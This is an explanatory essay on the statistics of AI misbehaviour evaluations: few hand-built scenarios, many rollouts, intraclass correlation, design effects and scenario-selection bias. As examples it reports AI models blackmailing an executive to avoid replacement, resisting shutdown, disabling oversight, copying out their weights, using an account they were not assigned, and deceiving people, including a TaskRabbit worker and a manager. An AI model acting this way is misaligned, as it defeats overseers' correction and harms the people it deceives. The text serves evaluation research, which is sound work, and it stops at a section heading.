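# Few scenarios, many rollouts: clustered data in evaluations of AI misbehaviour

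## What these evaluations measure and how their data are nested

A propensity evaluation tests what an AI system tends to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave, rather than what it is able to do. Developers and outside researchers use such tests to estimate how often a model would, for example, disable a monitoring tool, falsify a record or threaten someone. The usual design runs the system many times in each of a few hand-built situations and reports one percentage. Runs of the same situation tend to resemble each other, so a large number of runs can make that percentage look far more precise than it is as an estimate for situations outside the test. The social sciences have long had methods for such data, but evaluators of language models came to them late. Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the literature on evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences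 know about analysing experiments.

Capability and propensity need separate tests because evidence about one can be poor evidence about the other. Earlier experiments had already shown frontier models disabling oversight and copying out their own weights when the prompt pushed them that way. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that this doesn't show whether a model would do the same when it has ordinary alternatives and instructions to the contrary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models access to dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found general capability largely decoupled from safety propensity. Some papers define propensity more broadly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers scales from −3 to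 +3 for rating models on similar tendencies. Tests for misbehaviour are usually cruder and record only whether a run contains a particular act.

### Scenarios, rollouts and scores

A scenario is one constructed situation with instructions, documents, tools and an opportunity to misbehave. In one of the seven tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built, the model has to submit a training job to a computing cluster before a deadline. It has an assigned account and an official way to request priority. It could also submit the job under a more privileged account that isn't its own. The incentive to use that account comes from the deadline and from what the model finds in the simulated workspace, and the prompt never suggests using it.

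A variant is an altered version of a scenario that keeps its basic story. The same researchers wrote eight variants of each task, changing factors such as whether anyone is watching, how high the stakes are, or whether the official route works.

A rollout is one complete run of the system in one scenario, from the first instruction to the last action. Each of ten models went through all 56 combinations of task and variant three times, which makes 168 rollouts per model and 1,680 in total. Data like these are nested: three rollouts sit inside each variant, and eight variants sit inside each task. So a model's 168 rollouts come from seven stories. (Terms differ between papers. What Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call an instance is a scenario in the sense used here, and their samples are rollouts. They keep the word "scenario"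 for a whole business setting, such as retail, with about a hundred instances in it.)

Evaluators run the same scenario more than once because the model may act differently each time. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. One different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different action. Sometimes a second model plays the user and simulates the tools, so the surroundings vary from run to run as well. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source testing tool that works this way. A single rollout therefore shows one of the things the system might have done. If the model misbehaves in that rollout, evaluators can't tell whether it does so nine times in ten or once in ten.

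An evaluator can switch the randomness off by making the model always take its most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This makes the answer repeatable, but it doesn't measure how models behave in real use, where the randomness is mostly on. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared greedy decoding with random sampling on ordinary capability benchmarks, using 50 sampled answers to each question. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% with sampling.

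Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, just to get steadier scores. His example is a set of true/false questions on which the probability of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each probability rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions (the average squared distance from their mean) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In this example, all the noise within questions turns into differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average away.

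After each rollout, researchers need to determine whether the behaviour occurred. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues check the final state of the simulated computer, for example which account the training job was submitted under. Many behaviours leave no such trace, and in those cases a second language model, the judge, reads the transcript. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had GPT-5.5 sort each transcript into an outcome category such as covert sabotage or compliance. Gupta and colleagues have the judge rate the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10, and count the behaviour as present at 7 or more. They also compared candidate judges with their own labels on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be the identical order), with the closest agreement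 at the two ends of the scale. Running more rollouts does not remove a judge's consistent mistakes, and Lynch and colleagues state that their error bars exclude judge error.

Whatever the method, each rollout is scored 1 (misbehaviour) or 0. The share of 1s estimates the scenario rate, the probability that a rollout of that scenario shows the behaviour. In a well-known test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model plays an email agent at a fictional company that is about to replace it with a new system, and it has evidence of an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of 100 samples of this scenario. (Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.) The 100 samples estimate the rate for this scenario fairly precisely, but they count as only one case for estimating how Opus 4 would behave in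 other scenarios.

### The two-stage model

To reason about several scenarios at once, statisticians describe the data as the product of two successive draws. First a scenario comes out of a population of possible scenarios and brings with it a true scenario rate, pᵢ. Across the population these rates have a mean, μ, and a variance, τ², which is the between-scenario variance. Then each rollout of that scenario is the toss of a coin that lands on "misbehaviour" with probability pᵢ. Writing yᵢⱼ for the score of rollout j in scenario i:

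pᵢ ~ a population with mean μ and variance τ²

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢ)

A Bernoulli draw is a single draw that comes out 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues use this model for benchmark questions, with pᵢ as the chance of a correct answer, and Milletarì and Kundu use it for AI agents' tasks. The rates need not follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example of a population small enough to check by hand. Three quarters of the tasks drawn from it have a rate of 0.2, and one quarter have a rate of 0.8. (Their rates are for success, but the arithmetic is the same for misbehaviour.) The mean is μ = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The variance is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675, so the standard deviation is 0.26. No task in this population has a rate close to the mean.

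Real scenario rates do seem to spread out a good deal. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks account for 84.9% of the misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some elicited the behaviour consistently and some consistently failed to, while those in the middle could tip either way. The coin-toss stage leads one to expect that last pattern. The variance of a single 0-or-1 outcome is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero when the rate is 0 or 1 and largest when it is one half. (Their judge's scores run from 1 to 10, so the match is one of shape only.)

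The population is a modelling device. Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and people who write blackmail scenarios don't draw them from it at random. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different sampling model, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### An invented dataset and its naive interval

Suppose an evaluator writes five scenarios and runs one model 100 times in each. The results below are invented.

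| Scenario (invented data) | Rollouts | Misbehaving | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| E | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 500 | 168 | 33.6% |

The quickest way to attach an uncertainty to the 33.6% is to treat the data as 500 tosses of one coin. The variance of one toss is then 0.336 × 0.664, or about 0.223. Averaging n independent tosses divides that variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from the true value if someone repeated the whole exercise:

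SE = √(0.336 × 0.664 / 500) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is 33.6% ± 4.1 percentage points, or about 29.5% to 37.7%. The "95%" means that if many evaluators repeated the exercise and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the formula's assumptions hold.

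They don't hold here if the true value is the population mean μ. The formula needs 500 independent outcomes, all with the same probability of misbehaviour. Two outcomes are independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the 500 rollouts met these conditions, each scenario would show about 34 misbehaving runs, and the count would fall between 24 and 43 about 95% of the time. The evaluator's counts were 96, 60, 10, 2 and 0, all outside that range.

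The naive interval would be appropriate for 500 independently drawn scenarios with one rollout each. Every rollout would then be an independent draw from the population, with an overall chance μ of misbehaviour, even though the underlying rates differ between scenarios. Five scenarios with a hundred rollouts each also give 500 rollouts, but these are not 500 independent draws from the population, so the formula does not apply.

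### Independent within a scenario, correlated across draws

Rollouts of one scenario are independent in one sense and dependent in another. They are independent given the scenario, because each run starts from the same files and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs. If scenario B's true rate of misbehaviour is 60%, the second run has a 60% chance of misbehaving whether or not the first one did.

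Suppose a colleague picks one of the five scenarios at random and runs it twice without telling us which it is. If we treat the observed rates as the true ones, the second run has a 33.6% chance of misbehaving before we see any result. If the first run misbehaved, that chance rises to 77%, because the scenario is now very probably A or B. If the first run was clean, it falls to 12%. Neither run influences the other, but they share a scenario, and each result is evidence about which one it is.

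For a fixed scenario, two rollouts both misbehave with probability pᵢ². Averaged over the draw of the scenario, this probability is μ² + τ². Two unrelated rollouts would both misbehave with probability μ². The difference, τ², is the covariance of two rollouts of the same scenario, which equals the between-scenario variance. (In the colleague's game, both runs misbehave 25.8% of the time, against 11.3% if they were unrelated.) The covariance is zero for rollouts of two separately drawn scenarios, and also for rollouts of the same scenario if every scenario has the same rate. The intraclass correlation measures the strength of this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1.

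Responses can be clustered even when no prompt is repeated word for word. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about sets of attack prompts, which tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so responses within a family of prompts are correlated. Responses to eight variants of one story may be correlated for the same reason.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make a standard error much too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, gave each a random success rate between 0 and 1, and ran each 20 times. The average was 0.4825 however they analysed it. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while an analysis that kept track of which run belonged to which task gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. When they repeated the comparison with different numbers of runs per task, up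 to 100, the first standard error kept shrinking as runs were added, but the second still included the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks, which is four times as many as the invented evaluator has.

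## Deciding which situations the result is meant to cover

The evaluator with five scenarios and 500 rollouts could make three different claims. An *existence claim* is that the model can misbehave in this way. A *fixed-set claim* is that it does so in about 34% of runs, averaged over these five scenarios. A *population claim* is that it does so about 34% of the time in some wider class of situations, of which the five are examples. Each claim has its own target of inference (the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate) and needs a different measure of uncertainty. The data are the same in all three cases, so the evaluator can't use them to determine which target is right.

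### What can go wrong with each claim

An existence claim needs only one genuine instance of misbehaviour, so a confidence interval for the rate has no bearing on it. However, an apparent instance may be a scoring error. In scenario D, the scorer marked two of the 100 runs as misbehaviour. If the scorer is a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, it would flag two or more of the 100 runs about 26% of the time even if the model never misbehaved in D. The remedy is to read the two transcripts and check whether either shows genuine misbehaviour.

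For the fixed-set claim, imagine repeating the evaluation with the same five scenarios. Their true rates stay where they were, and only the coin tosses come out differently. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance for this case: add up the variances of the individual scenarios' observed rates and divide by the square of the number of scenarios. With five scenarios and 100 rollouts each, the standard error is

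SE = (1/5) × √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 100 )

Scenario B contributes 0.24 to the sum, C 0.09, A about 0.04, D about 0.02 and E nothing. The total is 0.388, and the standard error comes to 1.2 percentage points, for a 95% interval of about 31.2% to 36.0%. (The true figure may be a little larger. E drops out because its observed rate is zero, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that an observed zero doesn't establish a true rate of zero.)

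This is smaller than the naive 2.1 points because the naive formula used a variance of 0.2231 per run. Of that, 0.0776 is the average run-to-run variance within a scenario, and the other 0.1455 comes from the differences between the five scenarios' rates. The second part belongs in the formula only if chance decides how many runs come from each scenario. Here the evaluator always runs each scenario exactly 100 times, so the differences between rates don't change the average from one repetition of the evaluation to the next.

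For the population claim, each imagined repetition uses five new scenarios, so the result depends heavily on which scenarios are drawn. The clustered standard error, computed from variation between scenarios instead of between single runs, is about 19 points. More rollouts would shrink the 1.2-point standard error but barely change the 19-point one.

So the naive standard error is too large for the fixed set and far too small for the population. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, the standard error for the fixed set of tasks (2.0 points) is also smaller than the naive one.

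### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists argued over the same choice in the 1970s. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and times 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. An ordinary analysis treats the 40 words as fixed and tests whether the difference would hold up with 50 other people. But the conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general, so the researcher should also test whether it would hold up with 40 other words. If a few of the verbs are unusually hard to recognise, every participant will be slow on them, and testing more participants will make the result look more certain without showing whether it holds for other verbs.

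Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in his 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Items are a fixed effect when the researcher cares only about those items, and a random effect when they stand in for others that could have been used. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a later summary on his research page, Clark wrote that ignoring the sampling of items produces statistical claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson checked this by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for chance in the participants alone, or in the words alone, gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. The remedy Clark favoured, which allows for both, was very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so it would miss real differences.

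Other psychologists replied that researchers seldom pick their words at random. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, wrote that Clark had profoundly influenced how the field analysed its data, but that misconceptions were common in how people applied his critique. According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, which summarise their case, Clark's correction assumes that the words in each condition are drawn randomly and independently. A careful researcher may instead match each word in one condition with a similar word in the other, or use every word in both conditions with different participants. Most of the variation between words then cancels out of the comparison, and the ordinary analysis of participants is good enough.

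The reply works for comparisons. If an evaluator runs the same scenarios with and without a threat to the model, the two conditions are matched in this sense, and each scenario's general tendency to provoke misbehaviour largely cancels out. The threat might still have a different effect in other scenarios. A single percentage such as 33.6% comes from only one condition, so the scenarios' general tendencies don't cancel out.

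Deliberate choice of scenarios is a fair reason not to treat them as a random sample, but it gives the evaluator no statistical basis for claims about other scenarios. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni has described a conservative default for such cases, which is to assume that a finding holds only in situations identical or very similar to the ones studied. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who quotes the passage in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, thinks that even this can be too strong, because a pattern in a sample is sometimes absent from the situation that produced the sample. With three or five rollouts per scenario, that is a real worry even for claims limited to the fixed set of scenarios tested.

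### When economists should cluster

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023) gives a usable rule based on how the researcher got the data. One good reason to cluster is that the researcher first drew some clusters from a larger population and then drew units inside them, so that the population contains clusters nobody observed. Another is that the researcher assigned a treatment to whole clusters at a time. If neither is true, Abadie, Athey and colleagues advise against the adjustment, however much difference it would make. They reject economists' usual justification, correlation within groups, because it would support clustering people by age cohort just as easily as by state, and so gives researchers no way to choose between them.

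Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million units in 100 equal clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They assigned treatment to each unit at random, independently of the others, and then sampled about 1% of all units at random, so the sample included all 100 clusters. In one such sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100, or 25 times as large. When they repeated the draw 10,000 times, the intervals based on ordinary standard errors contained the true effect about as often as they should, while the clustered ones were much too wide. The ordinary standard error is right here because any repetition of the study would include the same 100 clusters.

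They conclude that data can show whether clustering changes the standard error, but not whether to cluster. The evaluator's five rates range from 0% to 96%, so clustering greatly increases the standard error. The right standard error is 1.2 points if the target is the mean over those five scenarios, because the sample then includes every cluster in the population. It is 19 points if the target also includes scenarios that nobody wrote.

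### What population hand-written scenarios could belong to

The usual clustered formula also assumes that the sampled clusters are a small fraction of the population, so the evaluator has to say what the population is. This is easiest when the population is a list. Suppose a testing institute keeps a library of 20 scenarios and the evaluator picks five at random. The quantity to estimate is then the mean over those 20 scenarios, a quarter of which the evaluator has already tested. The standard finite-population correction reduces the standard error from 19 points to about 16.5. If the evaluator tested all 20 scenarios, the standard error would fall to the fixed-set value.

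A written procedure can also define a population. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) randomly set 12 features of each test environment, such as whether the model has a stated goal or whether a human will review its actions. The possible combinations can be listed, so the runs of one environment are a random sample from a defined population. The researchers built the 11 environments by hand, some as variations on the same story, so the environments are not a random sample of this kind. If a language model writes scenarios from a fixed brief, the population is every scenario that model would write from that brief, which may be a narrow range.

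The population is vaguest when one person thought up all five scenarios. It is probably best described as "scenarios that this person, or someone with the same brief and habits, might have written". The 19 points then describe how much the average would change with another five scenarios from the same source. If all five are about office email, they provide no evidence about coding agents.

Readers of a safety evaluation mostly care about the situations a system will meet in actual use, and no hand-written set of scenarios is a random sample of those. Järviniemi and colleagues give several reasons why their own results might not transfer to deployment. They had tuned the environments to bring out unsanctioned behaviour, which might lead to role-play, and some models' outputs showed recognition of the test. A clustered interval doesn't account for these problems. It is calculated as if the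 scenarios were a random sample from the population of interest, so for most hand-built tests it understates the real uncertainty.

### Scenarios revised until the model misbehaves

Hand-built scenarios are often a sample biased towards misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the first versions of their environments typically produced no misbehaviour, so they changed the environments until some appeared. They believe this is common in misalignment research.

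The resulting bias can be calculated for Milletarì and Kundu's small population, in which scenarios have misbehaviour rates of 0.2 or 0.8 and the mean is 35%. Suppose an evaluator drafts scenarios from this population, runs each draft five times, and keeps it if at least three runs misbehave. Drafts with a rate of 0.8 pass this trial 94% of the time, and drafts with a rate of 0.2 pass 6% of the time. As a result, 84% of the kept scenarios are high-rate ones, and the true mean rate across all kept scenarios is 71%. Their trial runs show a higher rate, 79%, because some scenarios passed by misbehaving more often in the trial than their true rate would predict.

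Discarding the trial runs and rerunning the kept scenarios would lower the estimate from 79% to 71%, but no analysis of the kept scenarios alone would lower it to 35%. With 100 kept scenarios, the clustered 95% interval would be roughly 71% plus or minus 4 points. That interval is accurate for scenarios that pass the trial but far too high for the population that the drafts came from. The clustered standard error doesn't reflect this bias because it measures how much the average would vary between batches of kept scenarios, and every batch has gone through the same filter. The bias can also be downward. If a developer trains a model until it behaves well in certain scenarios, and evaluators then reuse those scenarios, the measured rate will be too low for situations outside the test.

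Selection can also distort a comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who builds an environment in which the model faces discontinuation, and sees no misbehaviour. The researcher keeps the threat and changes other details one at a time until a version produces some misbehaviour, then removes only the threat and sees the misbehaviour decline. A decline would be expected even if the threat had no effect, because of regression to the mean. The researcher picked this version for its extreme result with the threat in place, and a nearby version that nobody picked will tend to be closer to average. The decline therefore does not by itself show that the model misbehaves to preserve itself.

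Here is a version with invented numbers. Say that 5% of possible wordings give a misbehaviour rate of 40% and all the others give zero. Adding or removing the threat changes which wordings work but not how many, so on average the threat has no effect. A researcher who tries out wordings with the threat in place will need about 20 attempts to find one that works. Without the threat, that same wording is no more likely to work than any other, and its expected rate is 2%. The comparison comes out as 40% against 2%. A thousand more rollouts of each version would only confirm it, since the difference is real for this one wording and false as a statement about threats. (The assumption that the threat completely reshuffles the wordings is extreme. The more a wording's effect carries over, the smaller the false difference.)

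To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly drawn settings of their 12 features and tried to raise the average rate across all of them. In the invented example, the researcher would judge each wording by its average over the versions with and without the threat, so no wording would gain an advantage by luck. Järviniemi and colleagues also randomly chose which models to test revisions on, so that the environments wouldn't be fitted to the quirks of one model.

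Both precautions seem sound to the extent that the researchers could carry them out, and they make the comparisons between conditions more believable. They don't make the absolute rates more believable, because the researchers were still revising environments to produce more misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't address ecological validity, meaning whether results carry over to natural settings.

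### Anecdotes and existence proofs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people did not intend them to have. A large part of its criticism is that researchers tend to build scenarios around the result they want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those researchers collected remarkable moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

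Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in some famous AI results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 is widely cited for a story in which the model deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get past a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. According to its supplementary materials, the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such tests show what models can do, but they think the tests reveal little about how common the behaviour would be in a less contrived setting.

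Defenders of these tests can answer that one scenario is enough to show that a failure is possible, and some researchers never claimed more. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote the researchers who ran a test in which a model traded on an insider tip and then misled its manager about it. Those researchers called their single example an existence proof and declined to infer anything about how likely such behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues also accept the search for misbehaviour on these terms, as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

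Large numbers of rollouts partly meet the demand for replication. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call may be an honest mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. In scenario A the model misbehaved in 96 of 100 runs, which a stray random choice of words cannot explain. But Summerfield and colleagues also ask whether the particular circumstances provoked the behaviour, and those were the same in all 100 runs, as if the player had made 96 bad calls on replays of a single serve. The runs therefore do not answer their objection to claims about the model's general tendencies.

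The existence-proof reply is right that the misbehaviour can occur, but it gives weak support to any broader claim. If a model resists shutdown in an environment built for the purpose, Järviniemi and colleagues see at least two possible explanations. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation. Or researchers may be able to get models to do almost anything by crafting the right environment, in which case the result has little to do with shutdown. To tell such cases apart, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of the test but swapping in a harmless story. For example, a tester could instruct a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, and see whether it wavers just as much. The number of scenarios researchers tried also matters. Misbehaviour in the first scenario they wrote is much better evidence of a general tendency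 than misbehaviour in the two-hundredth draft, even if the transcripts look alike.

A developer who wants to repair a weakness may need only an existence proof. Problems arise when a paper's wording claims more than that. Summerfield and colleagues quote the abstract of a well-known paper that lists five models and concludes that they "readily engage in such behaviours". "Readily" is a claim about rates across situations, so it needs the same evidence as any other claim about a population.

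Observations from real use can show that a behaviour exists without relying on a contrived scenario. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, went through more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behaviours that researchers had previously reported only from experiments, which is good evidence that such behaviour also happens outside researchers' scenarios. Dividing 698 by 183,000 would not give the rate of scheming in real use, though, because the search terms included words to do with scheming, and people tend to post transcripts in which something odd happened. These incidents have therefore been through a filter much like the evaluator's five trial runs.

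## Measuring how much rollouts of one scenario repeat each other

An evaluator who wants to make a population claim from 500 rollouts across five scenarios needs to know the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. It depends on how closely rollouts of the same scenario resemble each other. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with the same number of independent observations. The statistician Leslie Kish named it in a 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

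### Deriving the design effect

Take k scenarios with m rollouts each. Dividing τ², the covariance of two rollouts of the same scenario, by μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single outcome, gives the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ρ = τ² / [μ(1 − μ)]

ρ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario, and also the share of total outcome variance that lies between scenarios. It equals 1 if every scenario produces the misbehaviour in all of its rollouts or in none. In Milletarì and Kundu's small population, with its rates of 0.2 and 0.8, ρ is 0.0675 / 0.2275, or about 0.30.

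The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Each scenario contributes m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρμ(1 − μ). Pairs of rollouts from different scenarios contribute nothing. Over k scenarios this comes to

Var(sum) = k × μ(1 − μ) × [m + m(m − 1)ρ]

The average is the sum divided by km, so its variance is this expression divided by (km)²:

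Var(average) = [μ(1 − μ) / km] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance that km independent observations would have. The second is the design effect. The effective sample size is therefore

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

We can check this against Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. If task rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and μ(1 − μ) is 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. The design effect is then 7.3, and the naive standard error should be too small by a factor of √7.3, or 2.7. In the simulation, the factor was 2.9.

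### A ceiling on what more rollouts can add

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m turns it into k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. As m grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks to nothing, and the effective size approaches k/ρ. It can't go beyond that, however many rollouts the evaluator runs. For five scenarios with 100 rollouts each:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Ceiling with unlimited rollouts |
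|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 251 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 70.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

An independent observation here is a single run of a new scenario. So if ρ is 0.7, running five scenarios a hundred times each gives about the same precision as running seven scenarios once each.

The effective sample size is only sometimes close to the number of scenarios. With m rollouts per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, each scenario counts as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent observations, which is never less than 1 or more than 1/ρ. With 100 rollouts per scenario, the effective size is within 10% of the scenario count only if ρ is about 0.91 or higher. It is about twice the scenario count when ρ is 0.5 and about nine times the count when ρ is 0.1. With one rollout per scenario, the two are equal whatever ρ is. The effective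 size is close to the total number of rollouts only if (m − 1)ρ is much smaller than 1. With 100 rollouts per scenario, even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the effective size to about half the total.

An effective size of 46 describes the precision of the average, but the evaluator still has only five scenarios from which to judge how much the rates vary. That precision is therefore harder to estimate than it would be with 46 scenarios.

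### Estimating ρ from yes/no outcomes

The usual estimator comes from one-way analysis of variance, a method that compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. It needs two quantities. The mean square between scenarios (MSB) is m times the sample variance of the observed rates. The mean square within scenarios (MSW) is the pooled variance of single outcomes around their own scenario's rate. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives the estimator as

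ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW]

Textbooks usually present it for continuous measurements, but medical researchers also use it for yes/no outcomes. For example, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* applied it to whether a clinic had examined a patient's feet. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases* cites earlier work in which it performed well for yes/no outcomes over a wide range of correlations and cluster sizes.

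For the invented dataset, the observed rates are 0.96, 0.60, 0.10, 0.02 and 0. Their squared distances from the mean of 0.336 add up to 0.7275. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of scenarios) gives a sample variance of 0.1819, and multiplying by 100 gives an MSB of 18.19. For MSW, add up 100 × p̂(1 − p̂) over the five scenarios, which gives 38.8, and divide by 5 × 99 to get 0.0784. Then

ρ̂ = (18.19 − 0.078) / (18.19 + 99 × 0.078) ≈ 0.70

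The design effect is about 70 and the effective sample size about 7.1. The same calculation reproduces the clustered standard error of 19 points, since the variance of the average is MSB / 500 = 0.0364, and its square root is 0.19. Multiplying the naive standard error of 2.1 points by √70 gives only 17.7 points, because the naive formula understates the total variance when there are only five scenarios.

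Subtracting MSW in the numerator matters when there are few rollouts per scenario. Observed rates vary partly because the true rates differ and partly by chance, and the subtraction removes the variation due to chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the ICC of repeated agent runs, but the formula it prints for the between-task variance is the variance of the task averages, with nothing subtracted. If all tasks had the same success rate and each ran three times, this formula would give an ICC of about 0.25 when the true value is 0. With 64 runs per question, the number mostly used in the paper, the error is at most about 0.015.

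The analysis-of-variance estimate can come out slightly negative when ρ is near zero, and analysts then usually set it to zero. It also tends to be a little too low on average. According to the sample-size review, this bias is small when ρ is high, and a maximum-likelihood version meant to reduce it is still considerably biased.

Software that fits logistic models to yes/no data may report a different ICC, calculated on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives this ICC as σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between clusters on that scale. It is the wrong ICC for the design-effect formula, which is based on the variance of the 0s and 1s themselves. For example, if the scenarios' log-odds are normally distributed with mean −4 and standard deviation 2, the mean rate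 is about 7%. The log-odds ICC is then 0.55, but the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario is only 0.25. With 100 rollouts per scenario, using the log-odds ICC would give a design effect of 55 instead of 26.

### Why ρ changes with the base rate

ρ depends on how common the behaviour is, because the scenario rates determine both τ² and the denominator, μ(1 − μ). If one scenario in five produces all the misbehaviour, ρ is 0.88 when that scenario's rate is 90% and 0.08 when its rate is 10%. The misbehaviour is equally concentrated in both cases, but in the second even the bad scenario usually produces a clean run, so two runs of it seldom both misbehave. If no scenario has a rate above c, ρ can't exceed (c − μ)/(1 − μ), so a behaviour that is rare in every scenario must have a low ρ.

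A low ICC can still matter. With 100 rollouts per scenario, a ρ of 0.08 gives a design effect of about 9. An evaluator also can't safely use the ICC measured for a common behaviour, or for a model that often misbehaves, to plan a test of a rare behaviour.

Mustahsan and colleagues' results on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, seem to show this effect. GPT-4o with web search had ICCs of 0.56 and 0.66 on the two easier levels. On the hardest level, which had 26 questions, its accuracy was only 6.6% and its ICC fell to 0.304. They interpret this as 70% random variation between trials, which makes single runs unreliable. Single runs are unreliable here, but an accuracy so close to zero also pushes the ICC down. At that accuracy, an ICC of 0.304 implies that the questions' true success rates still vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, twice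 the mean.

Following a convention from medical measurement, they label an ICC below 0.5 "poor" and one of at least 0.75 "good", because they want one run to show reliably how an agent will do on a question. But a lower ICC is better for someone estimating an average over a population of questions, because each repeated run adds more information. GPT-4o's 1,664 runs on the 26 hardest questions have an effective size of about 83. GPT-5 had a higher ICC of 0.629 on the same questions, so the same number of runs has an effective size of only about 41.

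Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless recommend calculating the standard error of an average the naive way, dividing by the total number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, this would give 0.6 percentage points. Applying the design effect implied by their ICC raises it to 2.7 points, if the 26 questions are treated as a sample from a larger population.

### Few scenarios give a poor estimate of ρ

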